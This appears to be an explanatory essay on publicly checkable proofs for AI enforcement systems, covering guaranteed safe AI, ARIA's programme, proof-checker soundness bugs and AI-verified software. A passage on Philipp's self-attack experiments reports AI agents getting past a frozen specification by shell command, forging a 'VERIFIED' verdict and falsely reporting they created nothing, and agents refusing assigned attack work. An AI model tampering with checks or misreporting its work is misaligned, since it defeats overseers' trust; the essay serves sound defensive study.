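# Publicly Checkable Proofs and Specifications as a Basis for Trust in AI Enforcement

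## What is claimed for publicly checkable proofs, and what would an outsider have to check?

An AI enforcement system is an AI system, with its software and hardware, that detects, blocks or stops activity its rules forbid. The forbidden activity may be dangerous work with AI, such as training a very capable model without permission. Some proposals would also put DNA synthesis machines, drones and chip factories under the same kind of control.

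Suppose a data centre rents out computing power, and the law lets customers train AI models without a permit up to a limit L of computation. A gate in front of the job queue keeps a total c, for each training run, of the computation it has admitted without a permit. It admits a new job needing r units only if c + r ≤ L. If L is 100 units and c has reached 70, it admits a job of 30 units but not one of 31. This check requires only addition, but a customer can split one big training run into hundreds of small jobs and submit them from different accounts. The gate therefore relies on a learned classifier, here a neural network trained on past jobs, to decide which jobs belong to the same run.

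The operator is whoever builds, runs or can alter the gate. An outsider is anyone the gate affects who has no control over it and no privileged access to it, such as a start-up that rents the machines or a foreign government. Outsiders have grounds for suspicion, because the operator may compete with the firms whose jobs the gate blocks, and those waiting to run jobs cannot tell whether the gate is secretly letting its owner's jobs through. The operator's good character offers only limited reassurance, because power of this kind attracts pressure. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, warn that small groups with too much power become targets, and that advanced AIs could probably persuade, bribe or blackmail them. They also fear that the first company to build a superintelligence might capture its own government.

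Under this proposal, the operator publishes a formal specification, which is a statement in a logical language of what the system must or must not bring about. The operator also publishes a proof that the system meets the specification, written so that a computer can check it. Proponents claim that outsiders then don't need to trust the operator, because anyone who doubts the proof can check it on their own computer.

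### How the claim took shape

David Dalrymple (known online as davidad) proposed an early version in 2022 in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. He asked what AI system could help end the "acute risk period", roughly the years in which somebody's uncontrolled AI might cause a catastrophe, without creating worse risks than it removed. His design separates three jobs that current AI systems tend to combine: learning how the world works, planning, and acting. People and AI assistants would first write a world model, a mathematical description of the system's surroundings that humans can understand. Representatives of the people affected would then state, in the language of that model, what must not happen. An AI would search for a plan only after these steps, and nobody would deploy the plan until a formally verified program had bounded its chance of breaking the rules.

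Clever but untrusted AIs would speed up this last step. davidad's condition was that their contribution "can only affect the checker's computational cost and not its correctness". Under that condition, a treacherous AI could slow the check down but could not get a bad plan approved.

Kolly and Segerie, who wrote a longer explanation of the plan in 2023 with davidad's help, describe its end product as a trained policy plus a certificate that the policy respects each requirement with a probability in a stated interval. They also report davidad's political argument that decision-makers who might otherwise race each other would find it easier to join a coalition if they could see how its AI would be governed and that everyone would do better than under the status quo. He cautioned that somebody would have to say who gets a strong bargaining position.

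Tegmark and Omohundro argue that people can accept a proof from an AI whose goals they know nothing about, because no degree of intelligence lets a system prove a false theorem, and checking a proof is easy even when finding it is extremely hard. They propose an enforcement scheme based on the view that "the only absolutely trustable information comes from mathematical proof." AI would write programs that carry their own proofs of compliance, and the makers of sufficiently powerful hardware would have to ensure that their machines run nothing else. Tegmark and Omohundro compare this to drug licensing, where a firm must satisfy a regulator before selling a drug, except that here the enforcement would be fully automatic.

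Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme has humans write the specification, with AI help, and bars AI from writing the proof checker, the small program that accepts or rejects a proof. They also expected that the powerful programs people deploy under such a scheme would generally not be neural networks, whose insides they thought too messy to verify easily. The data-centre gate departs from that expectation because its classifier is a neural network.

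The United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) then funded the idea through a programme directed by Dalrymple, and *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out the programme's thesis. The programme centres on a gatekeeper, a component that lets an AI system act only once someone has verified the action, or the system, against the specification. Dalrymple argues that testing is too weak because an evaluation covers only a finite set of questions. Even if it finds no unsafe answers, the model may still answer unsafely when a user asks something outside the set. The gatekeeper workflow would replace this sample with a claim about every starting condition in an infinite family of plausible ones. Advanced AI would help to write the world model, search for the proof, and train the controller so that a proof is possible. Humans would audit every change to the models and specifications,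 and a formally verified proof checker would make the final decision.

### The form of the guarantee

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named and defined this family of approaches. Its seventeen authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The paper defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee, produced by three components. The world model describes mathematically how the system affects the outside world. The safety specification defines which of those effects are acceptable. The verifier shows that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. In the best case, it also issues a proof certificate, which a simple program can use to confirm the result without repeating the search that found it.

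Without the variations, every such guarantee has the same form. System S, placed in world model M, violates specification φ with probability at most δ:

P_M(S violates φ) ≤ δ

For the gate, S is the admission program together with the classifier. The specification φ might require that no training run receive more than L units of computation without a permit. M has to describe how jobs arrive, how accurately the meters measure the computation each job uses, and how customers disguise their jobs. A proof that the gate never fails in any situation M allows is the special case in which δ is zero. Dalrymple's sample specification is more ambitious. It requires the probability that someone comes to harm who would have been safe had the AI done nothing to be less than one in ten thousand.

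The definition is also looser than the word "guaranteed" suggests. When nobody can find a proof certificate, Dalrymple and colleagues accept an estimate of the bound that becomes correct only in the limit, as computing effort grows. That may be sensible engineering, but it gives an outsider much weaker assurance than a proof, so the first thing to check about any published guarantee is whether it rests on a proof or an estimate.

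### Five links

The theorem is about mathematical objects, but the outsider wants to know whether a physical machine will follow rules that people can accept. Applying the theorem to the machine requires matching each symbol to a real thing, which produces a list of things to check.

1. The proof is valid. The certificate really does establish that S violates φ in M with probability at most δ.
2. S is what runs. An operator could publish a flawless proof about an honest gate and install a different one, with a list of favoured customers whose jobs skip the sum.
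3. M fits the world. If M assumes that a training run stays inside one data centre, a customer who spreads a run over three can get 3L, and the theorem remains true.
4. φ means what people think it means. The public may hear "no large training run without a permit", while the text of φ starts a fresh total each time a customer resumes training from a saved model.
5. φ is fair. Everyone may understand the rule perfectly and still object that L is low enough to stop newcomers, or that permits go to the operator's friends.

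Tegmark and Omohundro's argument about motives secures the first link well, but it has no bearing on whether φ is fair, because an unjust rule can have a perfect proof. In a later edition of the ARIA thesis, Dalrymple, the programme's director, sees a substantial risk that a recipe for AI that certifiably obeys arbitrary specifications will serve specifications on which the people affected had too little say. He adds that if the machine-learning part of the work succeeded, it would make accidents rarer but also make misuse of AI substantially easier.

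The proposals also address the links in the middle. Tegmark and Omohundro want tamper-detecting hardware, so that the proven program is the one that runs. davidad wants a world model made of many candidate models, in the hope that one of them is close to reality. But these are further claims that δ does not measure, and each needs its own evidence.

Let ε be the probability, in an outsider's judgement, that at least one of the first four links fails. If they all hold, the system breaks its rule with probability at most δ. If any of them fails, the proof no longer limits that probability. The outsider can therefore conclude only that the probability of a violation is at most δ + ε. Suppose δ is one in ten thousand and the outsider sees a 5% chance that the operator has swapped the software. The bound is then 5.01%, and reducing δ to one in a million only lowers it to just over 5%. Once δ is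 much smaller than ε, a stronger proof gives the outsider almost no extra assurance, and the effort has to go into the other links. Fairness is not part of this calculation because it does not concern how likely the gate is to break its rule.

### Why rivals were expected to care

The case for publicly checkable proofs is strongest between parties who distrust each other, and a small game in the first ARIA thesis helps explain why. By contrast, a company that wants a reliable controller for its own power grid doesn't need the public to be able to check the proof.

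Two players each choose between "safe design", which means using superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees, and "mainstream" development without them. An accident is worth 0 to both. Winning the race with unconstrained AI and no accident is worth 1. Dalrymple sets the chance of an accident at 50% for mainstream development and 0.6% for safe design. A safe player has a 5% chance of beating a mainstream rival, and a player who loses to a mainstream rival keeps 10% of the value if there is no accident. Safe design has a price: for ten years it earns only 16.9% of what unconstrained AI would earn. With future income discounted at 5.33% a year, that leaves about 66% of the total value. The expected payoffs to a player are then:

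| Player's own choice | Rival chooses safe design | Rival chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| Safe design | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Safe design is the better reply to a safe rival (0.66 against 0.51), and racing is the better reply to a racing one (0.28 against 0.08). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together and who each settle for a hare if they doubt the other. It has two equilibria, one where both players cooperate and one where neither does. The more familiar prisoner's dilemma has only one, as *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* points out, and in it both players defect.

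In a stag hunt, a player's best choice depends on what they expect the other player to do. With the payoffs in the table, safe design is the better choice only for a player who thinks the rival is at least 57% likely to choose it too. A promise is unlikely to make a rival that confident, but a certificate that the rival can check might. Dalrymple's later edition describes the programme's tools as the platform for a "global assurance mechanism", through which different actors verify certificates from each other's AI systems.

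The programme also hoped to change which game the players think they are playing. Dalrymple estimates that players at the time expected thirty years of research to yield 3% of the economic value. He labels this situation deadlock, where cooperation is not even desirable. A successful programme would shift those expectations to thirteen years and 6%, which would make the game a stag hunt.

Dalrymple sets the accident risk at 50% because it is the least confident value available, not because evidence points to it, and the game's result depends heavily on that number. If the risk of mainstream development were about a third and his other numbers stayed the same, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. Checkable proofs would then not help by themselves, because a player who knew for certain that the rival was safe would still gain by racing. The game also has a problem that different numbers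 would not fix. Its "safe design" describes everything a player does, but a certificate describes only one system, so a rival could present a perfect proof for one system and train another elsewhere. The game therefore supports only the claim that checkable proofs could tip the two sides towards cooperation if both already fear an accident enough and can rule out hidden projects.

### The change of course in 2026

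ARIA no longer counts on that happening soon. In the second version of the *Safeguarded AI* thesis, dated May 2026, Ammann gives two reasons for a new direction: frontier AI had advanced faster than expected in the first version, and timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow had "become less likely". Ammann, who now directs the programme, cancelled the machine-learning part and moved the £18 million set aside for it into tools for modelling and verification. The stated aim is now to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. One of the two explainers of davidad's plan had expressed a similar doubt earlier, when he reviewed the explanation some time after publishing it. He still thought it was the only plan that could use a powerful AI to end the period of acute risk in a somewhat democratic way, but added that it would probably not happen in time.

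Both judgements are forecasts about politics and timing, not about the mathematics, and neither shows that a checkable proof would fail to persuade a rival who saw one. But the second thesis is more explicit than the first about what a proof leaves unsettled. Ammann writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people have to audit carefully.

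Ammann also lists the portability of proofs among the programme's open challenges. A proof is useful only if the parties who will act on it can trust it, and they often sit in another organisation, such as a regulator who receives a vendor's safety case or a team that builds on someone else's verified component. They need good reason to believe that the proof is about the system in front of them, sometimes without seeing confidential details. Ammann says that zero-knowledge proofs (which show that a statement is true and reveal nothing else), confidential computing and supply-chain security offer relevant methods, but that adapting them to the scale and shape of this problem requires further work.

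## How can a stranger check a proof without trusting its author?

Checking a proof usually takes far less work than finding one, because whoever found it has already done the searching. For example, no choice of two yes-or-no variables x and y meets all four of these conditions: "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y", and "not x or not y". If some choice did, a doubter could try it, but a "no" without a proof gives the doubter nothing to try. Two variables allow only four combinations, so the doubter could check them all, but 300 variables allow more combinations than the observable universe has atoms. A SAT solver, a program that searches such combinations without trying each one, may run for hours and then report only that nothing works.

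*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) uses these four conditions to show that a solver can also output a proof that they cannot all hold. The first step establishes that x must be true, because if x were false, "x or y" would make y true and "x or not y" would make y false. The second step uses the other two conditions. Since x is true, "not x or y" makes y true, and "not x or not y" fails. The proof lists the conditions used in each step, so a checker only has to look them up and apply them in order, without searching.

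A certifying algorithm is a program that supplies such evidence with every answer. Its users don't need to know how it works or whether it has bugs, because a sound checker will reject any evidence offered for a wrong answer.

### A certificate for the gate

The data-centre gate keeps a total c for each training run and admits a job of r units without a permit only if c + r ≤ L. The operator claims that no sequence of jobs can ever take a run's total above L. Nobody can test every sequence, because there are infinitely many. The certificate is a single statement, c ≤ L, called an invariant because it stays true whatever jobs arrive. The checker confirms three things about it.

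1. The invariant holds at the start. A new run has c = 0, and L is not negative, so c ≤ L.
2. Every job preserves it. Suppose c ≤ L when a job arrives. If c + r ≤ L, the gate admits the job and the new total, c + r, is at most L. Otherwise the gate refuses the job and c stays as it was.
3. It implies the specification. The specification φ requires that no run receive more than L units without a permit. Since c is what the run has received, c ≤ L is exactly what φ demands.

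The invariant therefore holds before the first job, so it also holds after the first, after the second, and so on for as long as the gate runs.

The second condition covers every possible c and r, so the checker cannot try them all either and instead looks for a contradiction. A job that broke the invariant would satisfy c + r > L, but it would also satisfy c + r ≤ L, or the gate would have refused it. Adding the two inequalities gives 0 < 0, which is impossible. The certificate only has to list the number to multiply each inequality by before adding (here, one for both), and the checker does the sum. Philipp's certificates handle linear arithmetic this way.

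If a programmer had forgotten c and written the test as r ≤ L, then with L at 100 and c at 70, the gate would admit a job of 40 units and raise c to 110. The second condition would fail, and the checker would reject the certificate.

The third condition assumes that c is the true total, which may be false if numbers can overflow. If the gate stores its numbers in eight bits, counting past 255 starts again from 0. Suppose c is 70 and a customer asks for 200 units. The true sum is 270, but the machine computes 14, so the gate admits the job. The invariant c ≤ L still holds, even though the run has received 270 units. The certificate therefore needs a stronger invariant, c ≤ L and c = T, where T is the true sum of the admitted jobs. Overflow makes c differ from T, so the checker catches it. The programmer can fix the gate by testing r ≤ L − c, which cannot overflow while c ≤ L.

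Finding an invariant is easy here because the gate's test suggests one. No algorithm can find a suitable invariant for every correct program, and for large programs the search is often most of the work. But the checker checks a proposed invariant the same way whether it came from the operator, a competitor or an untrusted AI.

### A certificate for a probability

The total c includes only the jobs that the classifier assigns to the run, so a claim about real training runs has to use the bound δ to allow for the classifier's mistakes.

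Suppose a customer cuts a run into jobs of 21 units and submits each from a new account. The classifier has no earlier job to link the first one to. If it misses the next four, the run has received 105 units and exceeded the limit of 100. Suppose also that, under the world model M, the classifier has a 90% chance of recognising each later job, independently of the others, and that the gate permanently blocks the run as soon as the classifier recognises one.

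The certificate is a function V that assigns a number to each state s of the system, and the checker confirms four conditions:

- V(s) ≥ 0 in every state.
- V(s₀) ≤ δ in the starting state s₀.
- V(s) ≥ 1 in every state where the run has exceeded L.
- E[V(next state) | s] ≤ V(s) in every state where it has not. The left side is the average value of V after one more step.

Mathematicians call such a V a supermartingale, and engineers call it a barrier certificate when they use it to bound the chance of reaching unsafe states. The last condition ensures that the average value of V never rises above its starting value, which is at most δ. V is at least 1 at a violation and never negative elsewhere, so a violation that happens with probability p contributes at least p to that average. Therefore p cannot exceed δ.

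For the gate, let V be 0.0001 at the start, 0.001 after one missed job, 0.01 after two, 0.1 after three, 1 after four, and 0 once the gate has blocked the run. After one miss, for example, the average next value is 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.001, which equals the current value, as the fourth condition allows. The other states work the same way, so the probability of a violation is at most one in ten thousand. The plain invariant is the special case in which V is 0 while c ≤ L and 1 otherwise, with δ = 0.

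This bound covers one attempt. A customer who can start over a thousand times has about a 9.5% chance of succeeding at least once. The bound also depends on the classifier's mistakes being independent. Jobs from the same run may look alike, and a classifier that misses one may well miss all four. The true probability could then be close to 10%. The certificate would still pass the check, because the check concerns only M.

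### Programs that carry their own proofs

The operator should not work out which conditions the checker must confirm, since it could leave out the awkward ones. George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) gives this job to the recipient, in this case someone who runs a stranger's program. The recipient publishes a safety policy, and the program's author sends the program with a proof. The recipient's tool then reads the program and derives a logical formula that is true only if the program obeys the policy. The recipient's checker accepts the program only if the proof establishes that formula.

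For the gate, the recipient's tool would read the admission program and write out the three conditions on c ≤ L. If someone changed the program in transit, the tool would derive a different formula. The old proof would either fail to prove that formula or still prove it, in which case the changed program would obey the policy anyway. The recipient doesn't need to know anything about the author. Tegmark and Omohundro's enforcement scheme extends this idea from single programs to the world's powerful computers.

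In *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, Gabbay (2026) applies proof checking to individual actions, such as an AI agent approving an invoice. The agent would attach a short cryptographic proof that the action meets an agreed policy, which could also keep private data hidden. One of Gabbay's examples is a table that certifies powers of two. The entry for 2² = 4 has to point to the entry for 2¹ = 2, which in turn points to 2⁰ = 1. A table fails the check if it holds only the correct answer and points to a missing entry. A checker like this can reject a true claim because the evidence for it is defective, which makes more work for an honest author but does not mislead anyone.

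### Small kernels

Many properties of an enforcement system need longer arguments than these, and people write those in a proof assistant, a program for building and checking formal proofs in almost any area of mathematics. Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq) are the best known. They include a lot of code that searches for proofs, and an outsider can't be expected to trust all of it. The usual answer is to require that a small, simple program can check the finished proof, however complicated the tools that produced it. This requirement is called the de Bruijn criterion, after the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn.

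In Lean that program is the kernel. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), a report on a large mathematical collaboration that used Lean, describes the kernel as the smallest and most trusted part of the system, handling only a very simple language. A bug in the search tools outside the kernel may stop them from finding a proof, but the kernel should still reject a false one. This puts into practice davidad's condition that untrusted AIs may affect how long a check takes but not whether its result is right.

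The conclusion also depends on the kernel's theory, meaning its axioms and rules of inference. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) points out that a proved safety claim is true as long as the theory contains no contradiction. If the theory proved "the gate never exceeds L" but the claim were false, some finite list of jobs would take the gate past L. Anyone could trace the gate through that list and turn the trace into a proof, in the same theory, that the gate does exceed L. The theory would then prove both the claim and its negation.

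### The trusted base of the proof

A contradiction in the theory is much less likely than an ordinary programming error. The trusted base is everything that the proof does not establish but that must be right for the conclusion to hold. It includes the kernel and several things around it.

**Axioms.** Lean lets authors mark a gap in a proof with the word "sorry" or declare any statement an axiom. An operator could declare as an axiom that the classifier never errs, then give a valid proof from that axiom. Some shortcuts add axioms less visibly. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a Lean command, native_decide, which settles a question by running compiled code and adopting the result as an axiom. Anyone who accepts such a proof trusts the whole compiler, and known compiler bugs have let people derive contradictions this way.

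**Compilers and runtimes.** A proof about source code assumes that the software underneath behaves as described. A post quoted by jmason.ie (2026) reports 105 million test runs of a program whose author had proved it correct in Lean. The tests found no memory errors in the proven code, but they found one in Lean's runtime, which the proofs assumed was correct. They also found a way to make the program stop responding, which the specification had not ruled out.

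A checker has to parse the problem before it can check a proof. Philipp found that drat-trim, a widely used checker for SAT proofs, reads numbers with a leading zero in base eight. It takes −010 to mean −8 rather than −10, and so accepts a one-line proof that a satisfiable formula is contradictory. He also found that a solver, Sundance, ignores some of the commands in its input, so its proof can be valid for a different problem from the one the user posed. A checker therefore has to read the original problem itself and check the proof against that reading.

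Philipp excludes attacks on the hardware and operating system from his analysis, which is common practice. But an outsider who runs the check on the operator's machine would have to worry about such attacks.

### False proofs that checkers accepted

A soundness bug is an error in a checker that lets someone prove a false statement. One such bug is enough to prove anything, because every statement follows from a contradiction. *Lean4Lean* (2024) described these bugs as rare and found mostly in cases that developers had not thought to test. In the summer of 2026, AI systems began to find bugs in such cases.

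On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whether a simple rule for whole numbers always leads to 1. Lean accepted it. skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes a postmortem by Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, that explains why. The kernel builds a helper definition when it processes certain data types. The helper left out a part of the original that nothing else used, so the kernel never type-checked that part. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short contradiction on 28 July, and Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after his report.

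The disproof had also passed nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda did not share Lean's bug, but the version that accepted the proof was a week old and had an unrelated bug. The proof exploited both bugs by putting an expression that the old nanoda would wrongly accept where Lean would fail to check it. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) adds that the Lean bug could be exploited even against comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from people who may be dishonest. Openwall (2026) quotes de Moura's comment that "this is going to keep happening" and published a demonstration that proves 0 = 1 without any extra axiom, so an audit of axioms would have found nothing wrong.

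It did. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), dated 14 September, lists three more routes to a contradiction. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported all three after using the company's internal models. Nanoda accepted the false proof from one of them. Another overflowed a 32-bit counter, much as the customer overflows the gate's total in the example above, and worked only on machines with at least 18 GB of free memory.

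This can also happen outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 marking a nonsensical proof of the theorem as checked. The fault was in a function that extracts pieces of text. According to the September release notes, the compiled version of this function did not match its logical definition.

Lean's developers point out that the three September bugs need deliberately constructed input, so they matter only to people who check proofs from an untrusted source. Every outsider who checks an operator's proof is in that position. Tegmark and Omohundro's argument that no degree of intelligence lets a system prove a false theorem holds for a consistent theory, but a capable system can still use bugs in the checker to get a false theorem accepted. If the proof is published, people can check it again after each repair. The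 Collatz disproof, for example, passed in July and fails today. An enforcement system that had relied on such a proof would have had no guarantee in the meantime.

### Independent kernels, verified checkers and audits

The oldest defence is to use more than one checker. If two kernels each had a 1% chance of accepting a given false proof, and their errors were independent, the chance of both accepting it would be 1 in 10,000. The Collatz disproof shows why that figure is too low, since an attacker who can study both kernels will look for a false proof that both accept. Kernels may also share bugs. Lean4Lean, a kernel written in Lean itself, gave Lean another external checker, but it had the July bug too. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes it as derived from the official kernel's code and "not really an independent implementation".

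Proof checkers are now more varied. Lean Kernel Arena runs dozens of the same tests on Lean kernels written in languages including Rust, Java, Python, Fortran and COBOL. This variety makes a shared error less likely, although programmers who follow the same official description may still misread it in the same way.

An axiom audit catches an operator who has assumed the conclusion. Lean can print every axiom that a theorem depends on, and Rocq has a similar command. For Lean proofs, comparator accepts only axioms on a short list and disallows native_decide. An audit doesn't help when the kernel itself is wrong. To rule that out, someone has to prove the checker correct.

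### Checkers that AI agents wrote and nobody read

Philipp, who works at the German security company secunet, tried this on a large scale. He started from a weakness in Verus, a tool that verifies Rust programs. Verus turns a program and its specification into logical queries and sends them to a solver called z3. If z3 returns "unsatisfiable" for every query, Verus accepts the program without receiving a proof. Researchers have found dozens of soundness bugs in z3, so rewarding a coding agent for passing Verus also rewards it for exploiting those bugs.

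In Philipp's system, a human decides what to build and reviews the specification. AI agents, mostly copies of Claude Opus 5.5, do everything else. For each kind of certificate, they write a specification and a soundness proof in Isabelle, which generates a slow reference checker. Other agents write a fast checker in Rust, and Verus verifies it against a line-by-line copy of the Isabelle specification. Software blocks the agents from editing a specification after review, and a manifest lists everything that must still be trusted.

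Because Verus depends on z3, Philipp also ran z3's answers about the fast checkers through his checkers. This wasn't circular, because a checker produced with Isabelle, without Verus or z3, also had to accept each answer. All 3,726 queries from 20 Rust packages passed, but the packages were Philipp's own three checkers and 17 small examples, so the result is weak evidence about other people's code. For SAT proofs, the verified checker was as fast as the fastest unverified one on a single thread.

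Comparing these checkers with existing tools exposed soundness bugs in three proof checkers and five solvers, including z3. One popular checker accepted a proof whose decisive step had no justification.

Philipp then attacked his own system by planting defects and counting how many got through.

| Planted defect | Attempts | Got through at first |
|---|---|---|
| False certificate for a satisfiable formula | 5 | 0 |
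| Faulty translation from program to solver query | 39 | 0 |
| Edit to a frozen specification | 3 | 2 |
| Hidden gap in a proof | 4 | 2 |
| Test that tests nothing | 7 | 7 |
| Tampering with the code that prints the verdict | 3 | 3 |

None of the attacks broke the verified mathematics, but some got past the ordinary software around it. For example, agents could not edit a frozen specification with their editing tools, but they could change it with a simple shell command. In the most worrying case, an AI attacker devised a change that made a program print "VERIFIED" for a proof that the program's own verified core had rejected. The attacker's final report claimed that it had created nothing. After repairs, none of the planted defects got through. Philipp notes that this shows only that the repairs stop these particular attacks. He had wanted AI agents to invent attacks freely, but their safety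 training made them refuse or stop, so most of the attacks came from a fixed list.

No human read the proofs or the code, which run to 44,653 lines of Isabelle and 87,245 lines of Rust. This matters little for most of it, because a kernel or a verified checker has checked it. It does matter for the parsers that the system relies on without proof. When Philipp had 18 errors planted in one of them, the agents' original tests missed 15, including three that would have let false claims through. New tests catch all 18. Independent reviews also rejected one specification four times while the agents' own validator was reporting complete success. The reviewers may still have the same blind spots as the writers, because both were models from one family.

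People still have to read about 2,500 lines of specification and another 2,500 lines of the copies for Verus. Philipp describes a backdoor that only this reading could reveal. His specification requires that the checker never accept a false proof, but a checker that secretly rejects some valid proofs would also satisfy it. The gate has the same weakness, because a version that rejects every job from the operator's competitors would still keep c ≤ L, and its proof would pass.

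### What it takes to rerun a check

To check the gate, an outsider needs the specification, the program, the proof, the list of permitted axioms and the exact version of every tool. A proof may not run on a newer version of a tool, and an older version may contain a known soundness bug. A good release also directs readers to its main theorems. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a release that names each of its twelve main theorems, the file that contains it and the axioms it uses. A reader can then find out what was proved by reading twelve statements instead of 249 pages.

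Computing time is rarely an obstacle. On Lean Kernel Arena, the official kernel rechecks Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, in 33.7 minutes using 9.9 GB of memory, and nanoda does it in 16 minutes. Philipp certified his 3,726 queries in about 22 minutes on a laptop. SAT proofs can be large, but an ordinary computer can handle even his largest, which was 4.6 GB.

Setting up the check takes more care than running it. A Lean proof is a program that can run code on the machine that compiles it, so comparator builds it inside a sandbox. Under comparator's instructions, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, the outsider must never have compiled the suspect file before, because it could have altered the other files. The sandbox and the kernel must also work correctly. Reservoir, Lean's package index, has instructions for adding nanoda as a second kernel and guarding against a known hole in the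 sandbox.

The same instructions allow the untrusted party to supply only the proof file. The outsider must control the build settings and the file that states the theorem. Otherwise the operator could submit a sound proof of a weaker statement, such as one in which c resets to zero every night, and comparator would accept it.

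## How much of what an AI enforcement system does can be proved?

Even when a sound checker confirms a theorem, the theorem may cover only a small part of an enforcement system. For the data-centre gate, a proof could concern the ordinary software that adds up c and admits or refuses jobs, or the neural network that decides which jobs belong to one training run. It could also concern the world outside, for example by bounding the chance that anyone trains a very capable model without a permit. Proofs about software have advanced considerably, and in 2026 they became much cheaper to produce. Proofs about neural networks still cover only small networks or narrow properties, and proofs about the world are reliable only to the extent that their world models are accurate.

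### Verified software before AI wrote the proofs

The gate's program runs on an operating system, and a compiler turned it into machine code, so a bug in either could let a customer past a correct check. By 2009 two projects had proved software of this kind correct. Gerwin Klein and colleagues verified seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. Their proof that about 8,700 lines of C meet a specification took some 200,000 lines of Isabelle and around 20 person-years, including tools. Xavier Leroy's CompCert, a C compiler, comes with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the source program prescribes. That proof took several person-years and tens of thousands of lines of Coq.

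DARPA, the US defence research agency, then tested such software on real vehicles in its HACMS programme. Engineers rebuilt the software of several vehicles, including a helicopter, around verified components such as seL4, and professional attackers tried to compromise it. Ammann cites the programme as showing what is possible in principle, because the verified components withstood sustained attack. In the best-known exercise, the attackers already controlled a less critical part of the helicopter's software and still could not reach the flight controls. seL4 confined the damage to that part, although its proof did not make the part itself trustworthy. An enforcement system needs its operating system to contain damage in the same way, because one of its parts is a neural network that nobody has proved correct.

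### What AI has done to the cost

Twenty person-years to verify a microkernel is too much for most projects. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) had AI agents verify xv6, a small Unix-like teaching operating system that wasn't designed with verification in mind. xv6 runs on several processor cores, whereas seL4's verified kernel runs on one. The xv6 proof also covers devices that write directly to memory, which seL4's proof leaves out. The xv6 kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, and verifying it took 102 days and cost less than $3,000 in AI subscriptions, plus cloud machine rental.

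The agents wrote almost 1.27 million lines of Rocq, about 190 for each line of the kernel, compared with about 23 for seL4. The ratio is higher partly because the work was done at the level of individual machine instructions and included some user programs. A 24-core machine rebuilds and checks everything in 81 minutes. The researchers moved to a new version of the kernel 26 times, and the agents typically took about 35 minutes to repair the proofs. Repair time matters because any operator will have to patch its enforcement software, and a proof of one version does not cover the next.

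*Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (February 2026) reports a prover that found proofs for 341 of 660 theorems from seL4. In July, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) tested an ordinary coding agent on a different and arguably harder target in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*. They gave the agent one lemma at a time, had Coq check each attempt, and returned the error message for another try, up to thirty times. The agent proved all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a library for reasoning about concurrent programs, and 217 more about Rust's standard libraries. Earlier AI provers for Coq had proved between 12% and 48% of the theorems in their benchmarks.

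That result probably overstates the agent's ability. Experts had already chosen the definitions and stated every lemma, which is much of the work, and Iris's own proofs are public, so the model may have seen them in training. Agents do worse when they have to build more of the structure themselves. In *Vero* (2026), where agents had to produce whole verified software repositories, 82 of 344 runs succeeded completely. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found their agents good at proofs but poor at inventing abstractions. When verifying the file system, the agents reasoned about the raw contents of disk blocks and made no progress until the researchers had them reason about files and directories instead. The two researchers typed 6,058 prompts in all, about 160,000 words.

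Estimates of the saving vary with the task. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), about security software that agents wrote and verified in the language Ada/SPARK, estimates that costs fell by a factor of roughly 20 to 40. In *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026), turning a mathematical proof on paper into 1,938 lines of Isabelle cost $139 in AI usage. Neither figure includes the years of training people needed to direct this work.

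### What the software proofs leave out

When proofs are easy to produce, it is more important to read the theorem. *The Prover Is the Judge* reports defects that remained after proof, including an encoder that worked for only one choice of parameters and a key derivation with parts in the wrong order. For a while, xv6's theorem about crashes was empty because it assumed that every reboot started from a fresh copy of the original disk, so it could not show that anyone's files survived. An agent had noted this in a long design document, but the researchers found out only when they asked whether the work was finished.

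The finished theorem limits what xv6 may print on the console but doesn't require it to print anything, so a kernel that froze immediately would satisfy it. The theorem also doesn't rule out one program spying on another. A gate with this kind of theorem might never admit a forbidden job but still freeze for days, or leak a customer's model to a competitor running on the same machine. Specifications can cover both failures, but someone has to write them and prove separately that the system meets them.

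Outsiders should also ask how much of the system the proofs cover. Hickey (2026), in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, describes how one specialist directed AI agents for five weeks and produced an application, a verified compiler and a processor design that he submitted for manufacture. Hickey reports the proof coverage for each link in this chain. In the first submitted design, 288 of the 902 flip-flops (circuits that each store one bit), or 31.9%, came from designs that Lean's kernel had checked. AI agents wrote the rest of the hardware description without such a proof. An operator could truthfully advertise a chip like this as containing proven parts, even though most of its flip-flops would be outside those parts.

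### Proving something about a neural network

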